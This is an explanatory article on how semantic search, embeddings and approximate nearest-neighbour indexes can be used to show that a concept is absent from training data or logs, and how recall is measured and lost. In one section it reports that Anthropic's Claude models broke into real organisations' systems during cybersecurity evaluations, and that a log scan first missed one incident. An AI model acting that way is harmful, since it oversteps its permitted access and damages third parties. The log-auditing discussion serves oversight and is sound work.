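# Semantic search for showing that a concept is absent from training data and logs: how recall is measured, certified and lost

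## What an auditor must establish to show that a concept is absent

Semantic search finds documents by meaning. A trained model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the search ranks texts by how close their numbers are to those of the query, so a query about grief can find a letter that never uses the word. An auditor of an artificial intelligence system sometimes wants to use such a search to show that a body of text contains no instance of some concept. The text may be the data used to train a language model (a program that learns to predict text) or the logs a system produces as it runs. If the search finds nothing, the auditor still has to show that it would have found the concept if it were there.

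Research on machine consciousness gives one reason to check that a concept is absent from training data. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Edwin Turner proposed a test in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*. An examiner asks a machine about ideas that people grasp easily from their own experience, such as minds that swap bodies or life after death, and counts a ready understanding as evidence that the machine is conscious. Because a machine that has absorbed human writing on these subjects could repeat it, Schneider and Turner would keep the machine "boxed in", with no internet access and no information about conscious experience or neuroscience. The philosopher David Chalmers (2023) argues in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* that if the training material covered the features of consciousness that a system describes, "the evidence is much weaker". He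 challenges researchers to build a language model that describes such features although its training included nothing "in the vicinity".

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, described his own version in Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023). He would train a system on tightly controlled data about balls, castles and toys, perhaps with human teachers who make only the most superficial remarks about their experience. Then someone would explain consciousness to it. If the system answered that it had been feeling the same thing all along but had lacked the words, that would be "something to think about". He said nobody could run the experiment yet because it needs systems that learn much faster from less data.

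Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, come closer to a procedure an engineer could follow. They suggest removing every training document that contains words such as "consciousness", "perceive", "feel" or "subjective experience", or training a classifier on human-labelled examples and discarding whatever it flags. They acknowledge that no clear line separates text that bears on consciousness from text that does not, since poems about love and sadness describe such states too. A model trained on nothing about the subject may be unable to write coherently about it, although they think a roundabout description from such a model could be strong evidence. So much human writing mentions feelings and desires that the filtered model would probably be worse and sell less well, which is a serious problem when training costs many millions of dollars.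 Even very accurate classifiers make mistakes on a large corpus, so someone still has to check for text they missed.

The same problem arises in work unrelated to consciousness. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text on dual-use biology, knowledge that could serve both medicine and weapons, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models of proteins. People who test models on exams need to know that the questions did not leak into training. *Test of Time* (2025) examines a common indirect check, which compares scores on questions published before and after a model's data ends. Forecasters and historians want models trained on no text from after a given date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produced the phrase "Digitized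 by Google". Auditors of logs look for events. For example, the AI company Anthropic searched the records of its own tests for break-ins to real computer systems.

### Similarity, recall, precision and prevalence

An embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a trained model, that represents a text as a point in space. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the query "machines that suffer" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), the sentence "The robot begged them to stop hurting it" has (0.8, 0.6), and "Interest rates rose in March" has (0.8, −0.6). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, one multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

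cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| |v|)

All three embeddings here have length 1, so scores run from −1 to 1. The robot sentence scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against the query, and the interest-rate sentence scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The auditor sets a cutoff, either a rank or a score, and the search returns only the texts that meet it. A text's score depends on where the model placed it. If the model placed a story about suffering near other stories about farming, the story gets a low score, misses the cutoff, and nobody reads it.

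Suppose a collection of one million documents contains 50 that are relevant, meaning that they are instances of the concept. Prevalence is the share of documents that are relevant, here 0.005 percent. The search returns 200 documents, and a judge (the person or language model that reads them and decides which are relevant) correctly marks 40 as relevant. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, 40 out of 200 or 20 percent. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the audit found, 40 out of 50 or 80 percent. Low precision wastes the judge's time, but low recall ruins an absence claim. General accuracy figures conceal low recall. A search that returned nothing from this collection would be right about 99.995 percent of the documents and have a recall of zero.

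Perez and Long's word list would match irrelevant text and miss relevant text. The word "feel" matches every web page that invites customers to "feel free to call", and a novel can describe dread for a whole page without using any of the listed words.

### The three parts of an absence claim

An absence claim is a statement that a named collection holds no relevant documents, or no more than a stated number, under a stated decision rule. The auditor must choose the collection, the rule and the number before searching, because changing any of them changes what an empty result means.

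An auditor can easily define the collection too narrowly. In Sutskever's experiment, it would include the teachers' conversations as well as the curated text. Perez and Long warn that human ratings, which developers often use to adjust a model after its main training, can also shape what the model reports about itself, so the collection should include records of that stage too. To save money, Perez and Long suggest ordering the data so that documents about the concept come last, and keeping a copy of the model from before that point. An absence claim could then be true of the saved copy even if it is false of the finished model.

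The decision rule is the written test for whether a given document is an instance of the concept. A collection of two texts shows why an auditor needs one. The first text comes from a biology book: "A leech touched with a hot probe contracts and pulls away, because receptors in its skin respond to heat." The second comes from a novel: "She had meant to post the letter. Why hadn't she? It was the rain, she would tell him, and he would know it wasn't." If the concept is consciousness and the rule is built on the words that Perez and Long list, neither text is relevant, because neither contains any of those words. If the rule covers any portrayal of thought from the inside, the novel is relevant. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, argues that one would have to leave out mentions of thinking, understanding, reasoning and perception as well as mentions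 of consciousness. Adding those to the rule makes the leech text relevant too, if sensing heat counts as perception. The same collection therefore has zero, one or two relevant texts depending on the rule, and until someone writes the rule, the claim that the collection is free of the concept is neither true nor false.

People who plan such corpora run into these cases. *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, a 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, raises the question of what it would mean to exclude pain and pleasure from a biology textbook that explains how organisms react to negative stimuli. One commenter points to fiction, which is full of characters who wonder, want, remember and deceive. Removing all of that changes the language itself, but keeping it makes the claim of absence harder to defend.

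A filtering rule can be too wide for the consciousness test, which needs a subject that can hold a conversation. This limits how far an auditor can follow Perez and Long's advice to filter too much rather than too little. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, discuss one of Schneider's sample questions, whether the system could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To answer, the system has to know what survival is. They conclude that the test needs an "epistemic sweet spot", where the system knows enough to talk but too little to cheat. Schneider's wording moved in this direction between the 2017 article, which would deny the machine "any knowledge of the world", and the 2019 book, which Udell and Schwitzgebel quote as forbidding "too much". The later version is more workable, but an auditor cannot apply it until someone decides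 how much knowledge to allow.

Even rules about dates differ considerably between papers. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) uses a language model as judge and has it look for any event, data point or entity that did not exist, or was not public knowledge, before the chosen date. This includes a secret meeting that happened before the date but came to light after it. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) instead limits part of its training data to "timeless" examples, which it describes as free of real-world events, real individuals and specific dates, among other things. But its prompt for the model that sorted the examples is narrower and flags only facts that could become outdated. On its face, that prompt would allow "Napoleon lost at Waterloo in 1815", which the paper's description rules out.

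How many relevant documents an auditor can tolerate depends on the purpose of the audit. *Deep Ignorance* reports success by what the filtered models could do. They scored low on proxies for biological threats and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. A few stray documents might not matter much by that measure. A leaked examination question mainly spoils the score on that question. For the consciousness test, the tolerable number is probably close to zero, partly because of how critics would react. In a comment on the LessWrong proposal, a researcher already building such a corpus writes that he dreads announcing a positive result and then having someone find a clear discussion of consciousness that he had missed in the published data.

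### Why an empty result proves less than a hit

A single relevant document disproves the claim that a concept is absent, no matter how thorough the search that missed it. A search that finds nothing supports the claim only to the extent that the auditor knows the search's recall.

A search can have perfect recall over the transcripts it covers and still miss incidents in transcripts it leaves out. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which nobody discovered until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a case that the original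 search missed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* adds that the first review had missed a separate batch of affected transcripts, which suggests that the choice of which transcripts to search was at least partly at fault.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and reports that the new scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". Finding the known cases is some evidence of recall, but four is a small sample. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. The scan's designers also already knew what those four looked like.

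An empty result is much stronger evidence against many relevant documents than against one, so what an audit can establish depends on both its recall and the number of relevant documents that can be tolerated. If the audit has a chance r of finding each of M relevant documents, independently of the others, the chance of an empty result is (1 − r)^M. With r at 80 percent, the audit misses a lone document one time in five, but it misses all of three documents less than one time in a hundred. With r at 30 percent, it misses all three about a third of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, since documents in a language that the embedding model handles badly will tend to be missed together.

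An auditor cannot calculate r from a search that found nothing. Recall is the number of relevant documents found divided by the number that exist. If none exist, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and if some exist but the audit found none, recall was zero. An auditor who reports an empty result and a recall of 80 percent must have measured the 80 percent on other material, such as the collection before filtering, a similar collection that people have labelled, or documents planted for the purpose.

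Recall measured on any substitute material applies to the filtered data only if the search would find the remaining relevant documents as easily as it finds the substitutes. This is doubtful, because once a filter has removed every document containing the word "consciousness", any relevant document that remains discusses the subject in other words. Recall measured on the unfiltered text, where many relevant documents use the word, is therefore probably higher than recall on the documents that remain.

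## Embedding, indexing and querying the collection

A semantic search can miss a relevant document at several steps, and the auditor cannot tell which step was responsible from a single recall figure. The auditor first chooses the text to search, splits it into chunks, and embeds and stores them. The auditor then writes queries, and a judge reads the chunks that pass the cutoff.

### From raw text to a list for the judge

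A search covers only the files that someone loaded, which may be only part of the collection named in an absence claim. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for reworded copies of exam questions. They could afford to embed only 1 percent of the main training text, and they left out the data for training on very long documents.

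Embedding models accept a limited length of text, so a program first cuts long documents into chunks. Spiesberger and colleagues kept chunks of between 50 and 2,048 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. A minimum length removes menu fragments and page numbers, but it also removes a one-line forum reply such as "It hurts, and there is someone here for it to hurt." In a long chunk, one sentence about dread among 1,500 words on harbour fees hardly changes the embedding, so the chunk ranks with other texts about harbour fees. Shorter, overlapping chunks reduce this problem, but halving the length doubles the number of embeddings.

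The same model has to embed the chunks and the queries, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. The simplest query is the name of the concept, but "consciousness" will probably bring up encyclopedia entries and philosophy papers first, since they use that word. A description such as "someone notices what it is like to be afraid" can find text that doesn't use the word. A query can also be an example passage, which can resemble the target in form as well as subject, so an auditor might write one as a diary entry and another as a chat transcript.

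Spiesberger and colleagues used the benchmark questions themselves as queries and matched their format to the data being searched. For MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, they searched the main training text with each question and its solution as separate queries. They joined the two when searching data laid out as prompts and responses. If the judge reads everything above the cutoff, an extra query can add relevant documents without losing any, but it also gives the judge more irrelevant ones to read.

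A result can score high without containing the same concept, so a judge has to apply the decision rule to each result. When the judge is a language model, the prompt serves as the rule. Spiesberger and colleagues used a different prompt for each exam. For MBPP, the training text had to pose the same task or a harder one that includes it. For CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, a shared trick or insight also counted as a match. The percentages for the two exams therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

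### Overall recall as a product of four rates

An auditor can write the recall of the whole audit as a product:

recall = coverage × ranking rate × index rate × recognition rate

Coverage is the share of the collection's relevant documents that the search includes. The ranking rate is the share of the included relevant documents that score above the cutoff when the computer compares the query with every included document. The index rate is the share of the relevant documents above the cutoff that the search software returns. It can fall below 1 because fast software skips most comparisons. The recognition rate is the share of the returned relevant documents that the judge marks as relevant.

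Suppose a collection holds 1,000 relevant documents and the search includes all of them.

| Step | Rate | Relevant documents remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search includes the document | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Document scores above the cutoff | 0.80 | 800 |
| Index returns it | 0.95 | 760 |
| Judge recognises it | 0.85 | 646 |

Recall is 0.65, although no step lost more than a fifth of the relevant documents that reached it. A perfect judge would raise recall to 0.76. Lowering the cutoff until 95 percent of relevant documents pass would raise it to about 0.77 if the other rates held, but the judge would have to read many more documents. No later step can recover a document that the search never included.

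The product of the rates is exact even if the steps are not independent, because each rate covers only documents that passed the previous step. The auditor has to measure each rate on those documents too. If the search mostly returns oblique examples, the judge's high score on clear textbook examples is the wrong number to multiply.

### A search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates, training items that teach a model to solve a test question even though the wording differs. They looked for duplicates of items in MBPP, CodeForces, ZebraLogic (a set of logic grid puzzles) and the murder mysteries in MuSR, a set of long stories that a model has to reason through. They searched a random 1 percent of the pretraining data, the large body of text from which the model first learns, and all the post-training data, the smaller sets of examples that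 developers use afterwards to shape the model's answers. Together these came to about 260 GB.

The team embedded the text in about two days on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, using llama-embed-nemotron-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They then computed the cosine similarity between each exam question and all of the roughly 350 million embedded texts. This comparison skipped no texts, so the index rate was 1.

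For each MBPP and CodeForces question, the team took the most similar 0.1 percent of texts from each of five datasets. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 texts from each of these groups, either the most similar 100 or a random 100. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

Among 128,408 judged pairs, fewer than 1 percent of those with a similarity score below about 0.35 were true duplicates. The share rose fastest between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6.

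That cutoff works for collecting duplicates, but it is risky for an absence claim. Most of a large collection has low similarity to any query, so even a tiny rate of duplicates there adds up. If one text in a million outside the top 0.1 percent were a duplicate, about 350 duplicates of each question would remain unread. The judged pairs all came from the top 0.1 percent, so we cannot tell from them whether the true number is larger or smaller.

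The results also depend heavily on how far down the list the judge reads. For 28.4 percent of CodeForces problems, the most similar text was a duplicate. When the judge read the top 100, it found at least one duplicate for 75.9 percent of problems (an appendix gives 77.5 percent). An auditor who read only the top match would have cleared 72 percent of the problems, about two thirds of them wrongly. Duplicates were easier to find for MBPP, where the top match was a duplicate for about 90 percent of problems and every problem had one in the top 100.

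To check the judge, the team labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96 percent of the pairs labelled exact or equivalent. It did worse when the exam question was a special case of a broader training item, missing 30.4 percent of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5 percent for MBPP. These rates are rough because they come from only 23 CodeForces pairs and 20 MBPP pairs, each judged ten times. But they show that a judge's recognition rate depends on the kinds of relevant document it receives.

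Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds. They searched only 1 percent of the pretraining data, and the judge read only a small part of what the search ranked highly. Any duplicate outside the top 0.1 percent went uncounted, as did any that the judge read but failed to recognise.

False alarms, by contrast, inflate the count of duplicates. On MBPP, the first judge wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of unrelated pairs as duplicates. At that rate, it would have a 99 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 unrelated texts. The finding that every MBPP problem has a duplicate therefore depends partly on the recheck by the stronger model. Still, the study classes 40 percent of the texts in MBPP's top 0.1 percent as duplicates, far too many for false alarms alone to explain. The CodeForces figure is more reliable because the judge flagged none of the unrelated pairs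 in that test.

The study also multiplies the 40 percent figure by 0.1 percent to estimate that 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem. In 350 million texts, that would be about 140,000 duplicates per problem. But an appendix gives a figure of tens to a hundred, probably because it includes only the pairs that the judge read. An auditor who reports a number of relevant documents should say whether it is a count or an estimate for the whole collection.

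Spiesberger and colleagues also tested the usual methods of removing exam questions from training data, which look for shared strings of text. OpenAI's method for GPT-3 looks for shared runs of 13 words, and its method for GPT-4 looks for 50 shared characters in a row. No single method removed more than 6.5 percent of the confirmed duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.87 percent for CodeForces and 0.57 percent for MBPP.

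This is largely because the duplicates share few strings with the questions. In 63.2 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 42.9 percent of a sample of the MBPP ones, the training text poses a different problem that the same algorithm solves. One match for an MBPP task about sorting a dictionary by value was a few lines of code with a comment in Chinese. The comparison is somewhat unfair to string matching, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data with such a method, which presumably removed some of the easy cases.

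For MuSR, the study came close to showing that duplicates were absent. The highest similarity was only about 0.4, and the team found no duplicates when they read the top matches. This is fairly good evidence about the post-training data, which they searched in full, but weak evidence about the pretraining data, of which they searched only a 1 percent sample. If the full pretraining data held 50 duplicates, a sample of that size would contain none of them about 60 percent of the time. The team also derived the link between similarity and duplication from programming problems, and a score of 0.4 may mean something different for a long murder mystery.

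To measure the effect of a few duplicates, the team then trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. On MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the training set, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on clean examples. In separate experiments, training on texts that were similar to exam questions but were not duplicates produced no such gain. Four duplicates per question can therefore invalidate a test, but an auditor who discarded every text with a high similarity score would also remove many harmless ones.

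### What embedding several trillion tokens would cost

The Olmo 3 study can be used to estimate the cost of a full search. Its pretraining sample was about 60 billion tokens, or 1 percent of six trillion. Processing this sample took eight processors 48 hours, or 384 processor-hours, so all six trillion tokens would take about 38,400. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per processor-hour, that would cost about $96,000. Spiesberger and colleagues note that some of Meta's Llama 4 models trained on 30 trillion tokens, which would take about 192,000 processor-hours and cost about $480,000.

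These figures assume the same embedding model and speed, and chunks that do not overlap. They exclude the cost of the judge, which depends on how many chunks pass the cutoff. Halving the speed doubles the cost, and so does overlapping the chunks by half. A model with a tenth of the parameters should cost roughly a tenth as much, although it may rank relevant documents lower.

Storage is also a large expense. If 1 percent of the data yields 350 million chunks, all of it yields about 35 billion. With 4,096 numbers per embedding and two bytes per number, the embeddings would take up about 290 terabytes.

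An auditor who has written every query in advance can avoid most of this storage by comparing each embedding with the queries as soon as the model produces it, keeping the chunks that pass the cutoff and discarding the other embeddings. Exact comparison adds almost no computation, because comparing one embedding with 1,000 queries takes about four million multiplications, while producing the embedding with an eight-billion-parameter model takes about a trillion.

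The drawback of discarding the embeddings is that a new query requires embedding the whole collection again. Auditors usually think of new queries after reading the first results, so they have good reason to keep the embeddings. Reading billions of stored embeddings for every new query is slow, so most search software uses an approximate index.

### How an approximate index skips documents

An approximate index organises the embeddings in advance so that the search can compare each query with only a small part of them. Index recall measures what this shortcut loses. If N is the set of the k embeddings that are truly nearest to the query and R is the set that the index returns, then

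index recall = (number of embeddings in both R and N) / k

An index recall of 0.95 means that the index returned 95 of the 100 nearest embeddings. Index recall does not measure whether any of them are relevant.

Many systems use a proximity graph, in which each embedding is linked to some of its near neighbours. The best-known design is HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World). *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (Li, Shetiya and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The bottom layer contains every embedding, and each higher layer contains a random selection from the one below. A search starts in the top layer and repeatedly moves to a linked neighbour that is closer to the query. When no neighbour is closer, it drops down a layer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest embeddings found so far and stops once it has examined the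 neighbours of every embedding on the list. The search compares the query with an embedding only after reaching one of that embedding's neighbours.

The auditor can trade speed for recall. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) describes three settings: the number of links per embedding, the number of candidates considered while building the graph, and the length of the candidate list during a search. Raising any of them can improve recall. The last is the easiest to change because it does not require rebuilding the graph.

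A graph search can fail by stopping too early. *Dual-Branch HNSW Approach with Skip Bridges and LID-Driven Optimization* (2025) describes searches that get stuck at an embedding whose neighbours are all farther from the query, even though closer embeddings exist elsewhere. If clusters have few links between them, the search may end in the wrong cluster.

Some embeddings may be unreachable however long the list is. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) shows that when new entries replace old ones, some points can end up with no incoming links, so no later search can return them unless it starts there. This matters most for logs, where entries are constantly added and removed. An auditor can look for such points by querying the index with a sample of stored embeddings and checking that it returns each one.

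A partitioned index sorts the embeddings into clusters, compares the query with the centre of each cluster, and searches only the nearest few. In *Semantic Recall for Vector Search*, Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues (2026) tested an index of 542,166 Thai documents in 3,000 partitions, searching 15 partitions (0.5 percent) for each query. A relevant document in any of the other 2,985 could not be returned. Average index recall was 0.75.

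Compression saves memory by storing each number less precisely, for example as one of 256 levels instead of a long decimal. The software can still compare the query with every compressed embedding, but the scores contain small errors. A document whose true score is 0.501 may be scored at 0.499 and miss a cutoff of 0.5. To guard against this, an auditor can search the compressed embeddings with a slightly lower cutoff and recompute the scores of the results at full precision.

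### Worst cases for graph indexes

Graph indexes do well on standard benchmarks, but researchers have built collections on which they fail. *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (Indyk and Xu, 2023) describes collections of between 100,000 and two million points on a plane. In one layout, a large square holds 80 percent of the points and two smaller squares hold 10 percent each. The five correct answers sit by themselves, near the query. One of the small squares is also fairly close to the query, but only points in the other one have links to the answers. The search goes through the whole of the nearer square before it tries the other, so it never finds the answers if its candidate list is shorter than the number of points in the nearer square.

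Indyk and Xu tested ten graph-based and related algorithms with candidate lists as long as 10 percent of the collection. HNSW found an average of 10 percent of the five nearest points, Microsoft's DiskANN found none, and the best of the ten found 42 percent. A slower way of building DiskANN's graph let the search reach the nearest point within two steps, but it takes several hundred hours for collections of more than about 100,000 points, which rules it out for a training corpus.

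Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* that a better-designed graph of the ordinary kind cannot remove the problem. Their proof uses points at right angles to one another, at increasing distances from the centre, so that every point has the same nearest neighbour, the same second-nearest neighbour and so on. A search for any point in the collection passes through the others in the same fixed order until it reaches its target, so the average number of comparisons grows in proportion to the size of the collection. The result extends to cosine similarity and to HNSW.

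The proof requires as many dimensions as there are points, while real embeddings have a few thousand at most. For fewer dimensions, Daliri and colleagues prove a weaker limit that applies only to the simplest form of graph search. They also show that adding artificial points to the graph to guide the search can make it fast again. Indyk and Xu stress that their results do not contradict the good benchmark scores, and they advise checking the quality of the answers on each new dataset.

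An auditor has more reason than most users to take that advice. In Indyk and Xu's layout, the search misses a few isolated points that lie beside large, dense groups. The few relevant documents that survive a filter may be in a similar position, because the filter has removed most of the texts that would have linked to them. None of these studies tested a filtered training corpus, so how often this happens is unknown.

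Locality-sensitive hashing, an older method, does come with a guarantee. It uses random rules to group nearby embeddings and repeats this many times. Daliri and colleagues explain that, with high probability, it returns an embedding at most c times as far from the query as the true nearest one, where the user chooses c. This guarantee is little help to an auditor because, if c is 2, the search can satisfy it by returning an irrelevant text twice as far away as the only relevant document.

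### Index recall for relevant documents

Ordinary index recall counts a missed irrelevant neighbour the same as a missed relevant one. Kuffo and colleagues propose semantic recall, which counts only the relevant documents among the true nearest neighbours. To measure it, they run an exact search for each query, have a judge mark which of the top 100 results are relevant, and calculate the share of the relevant results that the approximate index also returned. This share is the index rate in the product of four rates, with a cutoff at rank 100.

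The test used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.83 million text passages, with 250 general-knowledge questions and a partitioned index of compressed embeddings. Average index recall was 0.863 and semantic recall was 0.932. For questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents in the top 100, the figures were 0.762 and 0.903. On those questions, the scores of consecutive irrelevant results differed by only 0.001 on average, so small errors easily changed which of them made the list. The relevant results had higher scores, with larger gaps between them.

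Kuffo and colleagues use this to argue that ordinary index recall makes an index look worse than it is. That is reassuring for most uses of search, but less so for audits, which resemble the questions with few relevant documents. On those questions, the index still lost about one relevant document in ten.

Semantic recall also leaves out every relevant document that exact search would miss. Kuffo and colleagues give the example of an ambulance emoji that is relevant to a query but that the embedding model places too far from it. Exact search doesn't return the emoji, so the approximate index's semantic recall is no lower for missing it too. In an audit, the ranking rate measures this loss, and an auditor who reports semantic recall as the recall of the whole search omits it.

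More computation can reduce the loss from the index. Kuffo and colleagues tuned the MS MARCO index to an ordinary index recall of 98 percent and got a semantic recall of 98.9 percent. Tuning it for semantic recall instead gave the same 98.9 percent with 14 percent less computation. The computation needed rises sharply as recall approaches 100 percent, and at some point an exact search becomes simpler.

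### Everything above a score, or the top k

Most search software returns a fixed number of results, the top k. An auditor doesn't know how many relevant documents there are, and so needs every document above a chosen score instead. With a top-k search, the judge has to read k irrelevant texts if the collection contains nothing relevant, and the search drops some relevant documents if there are more than k. A web page copied 10,000 times can fill all k places and push a different relevant document off the list. Adding more text to the collection can also push a document off the list, even though its score has not changed.

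*Range Retrieval with Graph-Based Indices* (Manohar, Kim and Blelloch, 2025) studies range searches, which return everything within a chosen distance of the query. The number of matches varies widely between queries. Among one million embedded scientific articles, 7,030 of 10,000 queries had no match within the chosen distance, while 34 had more than 100. Among 100 million images, about 81 percent of 100,000 queries had no match, while 158 had more than 1,000.

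A standard graph search cannot return more results than its candidate list can hold. Manohar and colleagues avoid this limit by doubling the list's size whenever it fills up with valid matches and searching again. They also save time by stopping early when the first few steps suggest that a query has no matches. Early stopping should be turned off in an audit, where the auditor hopes that no query has matches, because it could miss matches that exist.

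Their accuracy measure also suits an audit poorly. They divide the total number of matches the search returned for all queries by the total number that exist. They call this average precision, although it is a form of recall. A query with 5,000 matches counts 5,000 times as much as a query with one, so a search could lose the only match for many queries and still score well. An auditor should count these losses separately.

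Choosing a score cutoff is harder than choosing k. Manohar and colleagues point out that a fixed distance makes sense only if it indicates a match for every query, which is not true of all embeddings. In some of their datasets, a small change in the distance greatly changed the number of results. To set a separate cutoff for each query, an auditor can have the judge read samples from successively lower score bands, much as Spiesberger and colleagues did, and continue well past the point where relevant documents stop appearing.

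### Checking the index with exact search

An auditor who uses an approximate index can measure how many matches it misses by rerunning a random sample of the queries with exact search. For each sampled query, the computer scores every stored embedding and lists those above the cutoff. The auditor then checks how many of them the index returned. A single pass through the stored embeddings can serve the whole sample, so 200 queries need not take 200 times as long as one.

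The auditor should check index recall for each query as well as the average, because an average of 0.95 can mean that 95 queries have a recall of 1 and five have a recall of 0. Li and colleagues set a minimum recall for each query and a maximum share of queries that may fall below it. Their method uses queries with known exact answers to learn when the index's results are reliable, then tests on a separate sample whether the results meet the target. Queries whose index results are judged unreliable go to a longer search of the graph, or to an exact scan if the longer search fails its own test. They tried the method on collections of up to 100 million embeddings.

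A guarantee of this kind applies only to queries drawn from the same source as the sample. An index's performance on ordinary customer searches is weak evidence of its performance on queries about machine suffering, so the sample has to come from the audit's own queries. The guarantee also allows some share of queries to fail, and one of those could be the query that would have found the one remaining relevant document. An audit with only a few hundred queries can avoid the problem by using exact search for all of them, which makes the index rate 1.

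## Where similarity between embeddings departs from the concept

An exact search returns every chunk that scores above the cutoff, but a relevant document can still score below it. The scores come from an embedding model trained to match questions with answers, or sentences with others of similar meaning, but an auditor is looking for every text that meets the decision rule for the concept.

Suppose the concept is subjective experience, the query is "subjective experience", and the rule counts any text that conveys, asserts or denies that someone or something has feelings or an inner life. An encyclopedia entry that opens "Subjective experience is what it feels like to be a particular creature" will almost certainly score high, but most other texts that meet the rule look nothing like it.

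### What contrastive training makes similar

Most embedding models learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Contrastive training raises the score of each true pair and lowers the scores of mismatched pairs. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an easy way to get the mismatched pairs. If a training batch holds 1,000 questions, each with its own passage, the other 999 passages serve as wrong answers for each question.

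A common training objective is InfoNCE. For a query q, its own passage p and the wrong passages n, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(s(q,p)/τ) / (e^(s(q,p)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q,n)/τ)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the wrong passages, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right passage scores 0.8 and there is one wrong passage. If the wrong passage scores 0.75, the loss is 0.47. If it scores 0.2, the loss is only 0.0025, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

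Wrong passages picked at random are usually about a different subject from the query, and Shah and colleagues explain that training on them teaches a model little more than to separate broad topics. Developers therefore add "hard negatives", passages that share many words with the query or score high under the current model but are not labelled as answers. Some of these are in fact good answers, and training on them moves the embeddings of relevant text away from the query's.

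A model learns only the distinctions that its training pairs require. Unless some pairs match a query about subjective experience with a scene in which someone feels something, training does not directly pull the two together. If such a scene is in the same batch as a question about consciousness, the InfoNCE loss treats it as a wrong answer and pushes them apart. A high score therefore means that a text is likely to answer the query or is on the same topic. Even this is approximate, because the training data usually mixes several kinds of similarity.

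### Experience described, acted out or left to inference

The sentence "Warmth again, and with it the small private gladness that never reaches my face" describes an experience without naming the concept. It shares no words with the query, and its nearest neighbours are probably other sentences about warmth and faces.

*Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2023) studies the mismatch between an abstract description and the concrete sentences that fit it. A search for "an architect designing a building" should return a sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright designing Fallingwater. Ordinary embedding models rank a general remark about what architects do above it, because the remark reads more like the query.

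The team ran 201 descriptions against 9.55 million Wikipedia sentences and asked crowdworkers which of the top five results fitted each description. For four existing models, the workers accepted between 1.61 and 2.2 of the five on average. The team then trained its own model on descriptions that GPT-3 had written for about 166,000 sentences, and the workers accepted an average of 3.89 of its top five results.

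That is a large gain in precision. The team measured recall separately by adding about 11 fitting sentences and nine misleading ones to the collection for each description. Their model excluded misleading sentences better than nearly all the others, but it also found relatively few of the fitting ones. The models that found more of the fitting sentences generally returned more of the misleading ones too, but an auditor with a good judge might prefer one of those models.

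Fiction often conveys an experience without describing it: "Marta read the letter twice. She set two places for dinner, looked at them, and put one plate back." A reader has to infer the grief from the second plate. No word refers to a feeling, so the embedding probably reflects letters and dinner.

*Plot Retrieval as an Assessment of Abstract Semantic Association* (2023) collects plot descriptions and the passages of novels they describe. One query describes a character using drugs or something similar to knock another man out. The matching passage, from *A Tale of Two Cities*, never mentions a drug. Carton holds his hand firmly at the prisoner's nostrils until the man lies "insensible on the ground". Contriever, an embedding model from 2021, returned a passage about Carton's manner and his secret business. BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query,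 returned one in which someone says "It is too late for that", because the query also contained "too late". The query misspells both men's names, which made the search harder.

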